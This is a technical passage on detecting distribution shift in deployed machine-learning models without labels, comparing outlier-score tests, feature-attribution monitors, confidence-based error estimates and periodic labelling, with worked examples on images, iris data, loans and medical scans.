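In the image experiment, each step supplied one labelled and 15 unlabelled images, and the noise in the images slowly increased. The average error passed the allowed level at step 600. The monitor raised the alarm at about step 760, compared with step 800 for a monitor that used only the true labels, so the wait after step 600 was about a fifth shorter. In a test on a language model that answers questions, the wait fell from about 250 steps to 220, and a stronger second model shortened it further. These experiments allowed a total false alarm probability of 25%, so an operator who wants 5% would have to wait longer.

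### Proxies for harm

Without labels, an operator can test a quantity that should change when the model gets worse. *Test for non-negligible adverse shifts* (Kamulete, 2022) gives each input an outlier score, such as its distance from the training data or the model's uncertainty about it. The test compares the share of the batch that scores above each of many thresholds with the share of the reference sample that does, weighting the highest thresholds most. Its null hypothesis is that the batch is not substantively worse than the reference sample, so a batch with fewer outliers than usual raises no alarm.

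Whether a test sample counts as worse depends on the choice of score. One of Kamulete's examples divides measurements of 150 iris flowers so that the test sample contains only flowers from the densest part of the data. The test sample did not look worse on a score based on density. It did look worse on scores based on prediction error and on uncertainty, because two of the three species overlap in that region and are hard to tell apart.

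*Model Monitoring in the Absence of Labeled Data via Feature Attributions Distributions* (Mougan Navarro, 2025) monitors how the model uses its inputs. For each row of a table, the method computes how much each column contributed to the prediction, then trains a classifier to distinguish the contributions on new data from those on training data. A column that the model ignores contributes nothing, so a shift in that column alone causes no alarm. The method can still flag harmless changes. If a model adds two columns, and one rises by 1 while the other falls by 1, every prediction stays the same but both contributions change.

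Other monitors estimate the error rate from the model's own confidence. Zhang and colleagues object that two of these, by Amoukou and colleagues (2024) and Schirmer and colleagues (2025), rely on assumptions about calibration or error rates that are hard to check. If a model's average confidence stays at 90% while its accuracy falls to 70%, its confidence still implies an error rate of 10%, when the true rate is 30%. In the experiment with noisy images, the method of Schirmer and colleagues never raised an alarm.

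### What unlabelled inputs cannot reveal

The correct answers can change while the inputs keep the distribution P. In an economic downturn, for example, more borrowers may default although their loan applications look the same. In the extreme case, every label in a two-class problem reverses, and a model with 95% accuracy drops to 5%. The unlabelled batch has the same distribution as an unshifted one, so any test on inputs or features flags it only at the test's false-alarm rate, whatever the size of the batch. The Detectron can't help, because it learns from the old labels. Bar-Shalom and colleagues note that a bound on a classifier's error could also be used to detect shift, but computing the error would require labels, which their coverage detector doesn't need.

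With some assumptions about the shift, an operator can estimate the model's error rate without labels. In the simulation with two classes, the classifier misclassifies 6% of the left-hand class and 33% of the right-hand one. If only the class proportions change, and the operator estimates that the right-hand class now makes up 75% of the inputs, the estimated error rate is 0.25 × 6% + 0.75 × 33% = 26%. But unlabelled inputs cannot confirm that the error rate within each class has stayed the same. Podkopaev and Ramdas consider such assumptions often unrealistic. In an epidemic, for example, the share of sick patients may change while the virus mutates and causes different symptoms.

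### The case for testing any shift

The main advantage of a general test is that it can detect a shift before labels exist. A lender may wait years to learn whether a borrower defaults, and by then the model will have approved many more loans. Mougan Navarro distinguishes monitoring before anyone acts on the predictions from monitoring afterwards, when labels may be available. Only the first kind can prevent harm from the current batch. Vovk and colleagues propose retraining once there is enough evidence that the inputs are no longer exchangeable.

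A general test also doesn't require the operator to guess which harm will matter. Monitoring average accuracy with a tolerance of five points would miss a drop to 50% accuracy for one in twenty patients. If the cause is a new scanner that gives those patients' images very unusual features, a KS test on one such feature could detect the change with about 740 images. Without labels, the test couldn't show that the change is harmful, but it could prompt someone to investigate.

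The two approaches work well together if the operator labels some inputs whenever the general test raises an alarm. If a model was 90% accurate on the original data, labelling 100 randomly chosen inputs detects a fall to 80% with a probability of about 87%, at a false alarm rate of 4%. Labelling can detect a fall whatever its cause, including a change in the correct answers. But a change in the correct answers alone would not trigger the general test's alarm, so the operator should also label some inputs on a regular schedule.
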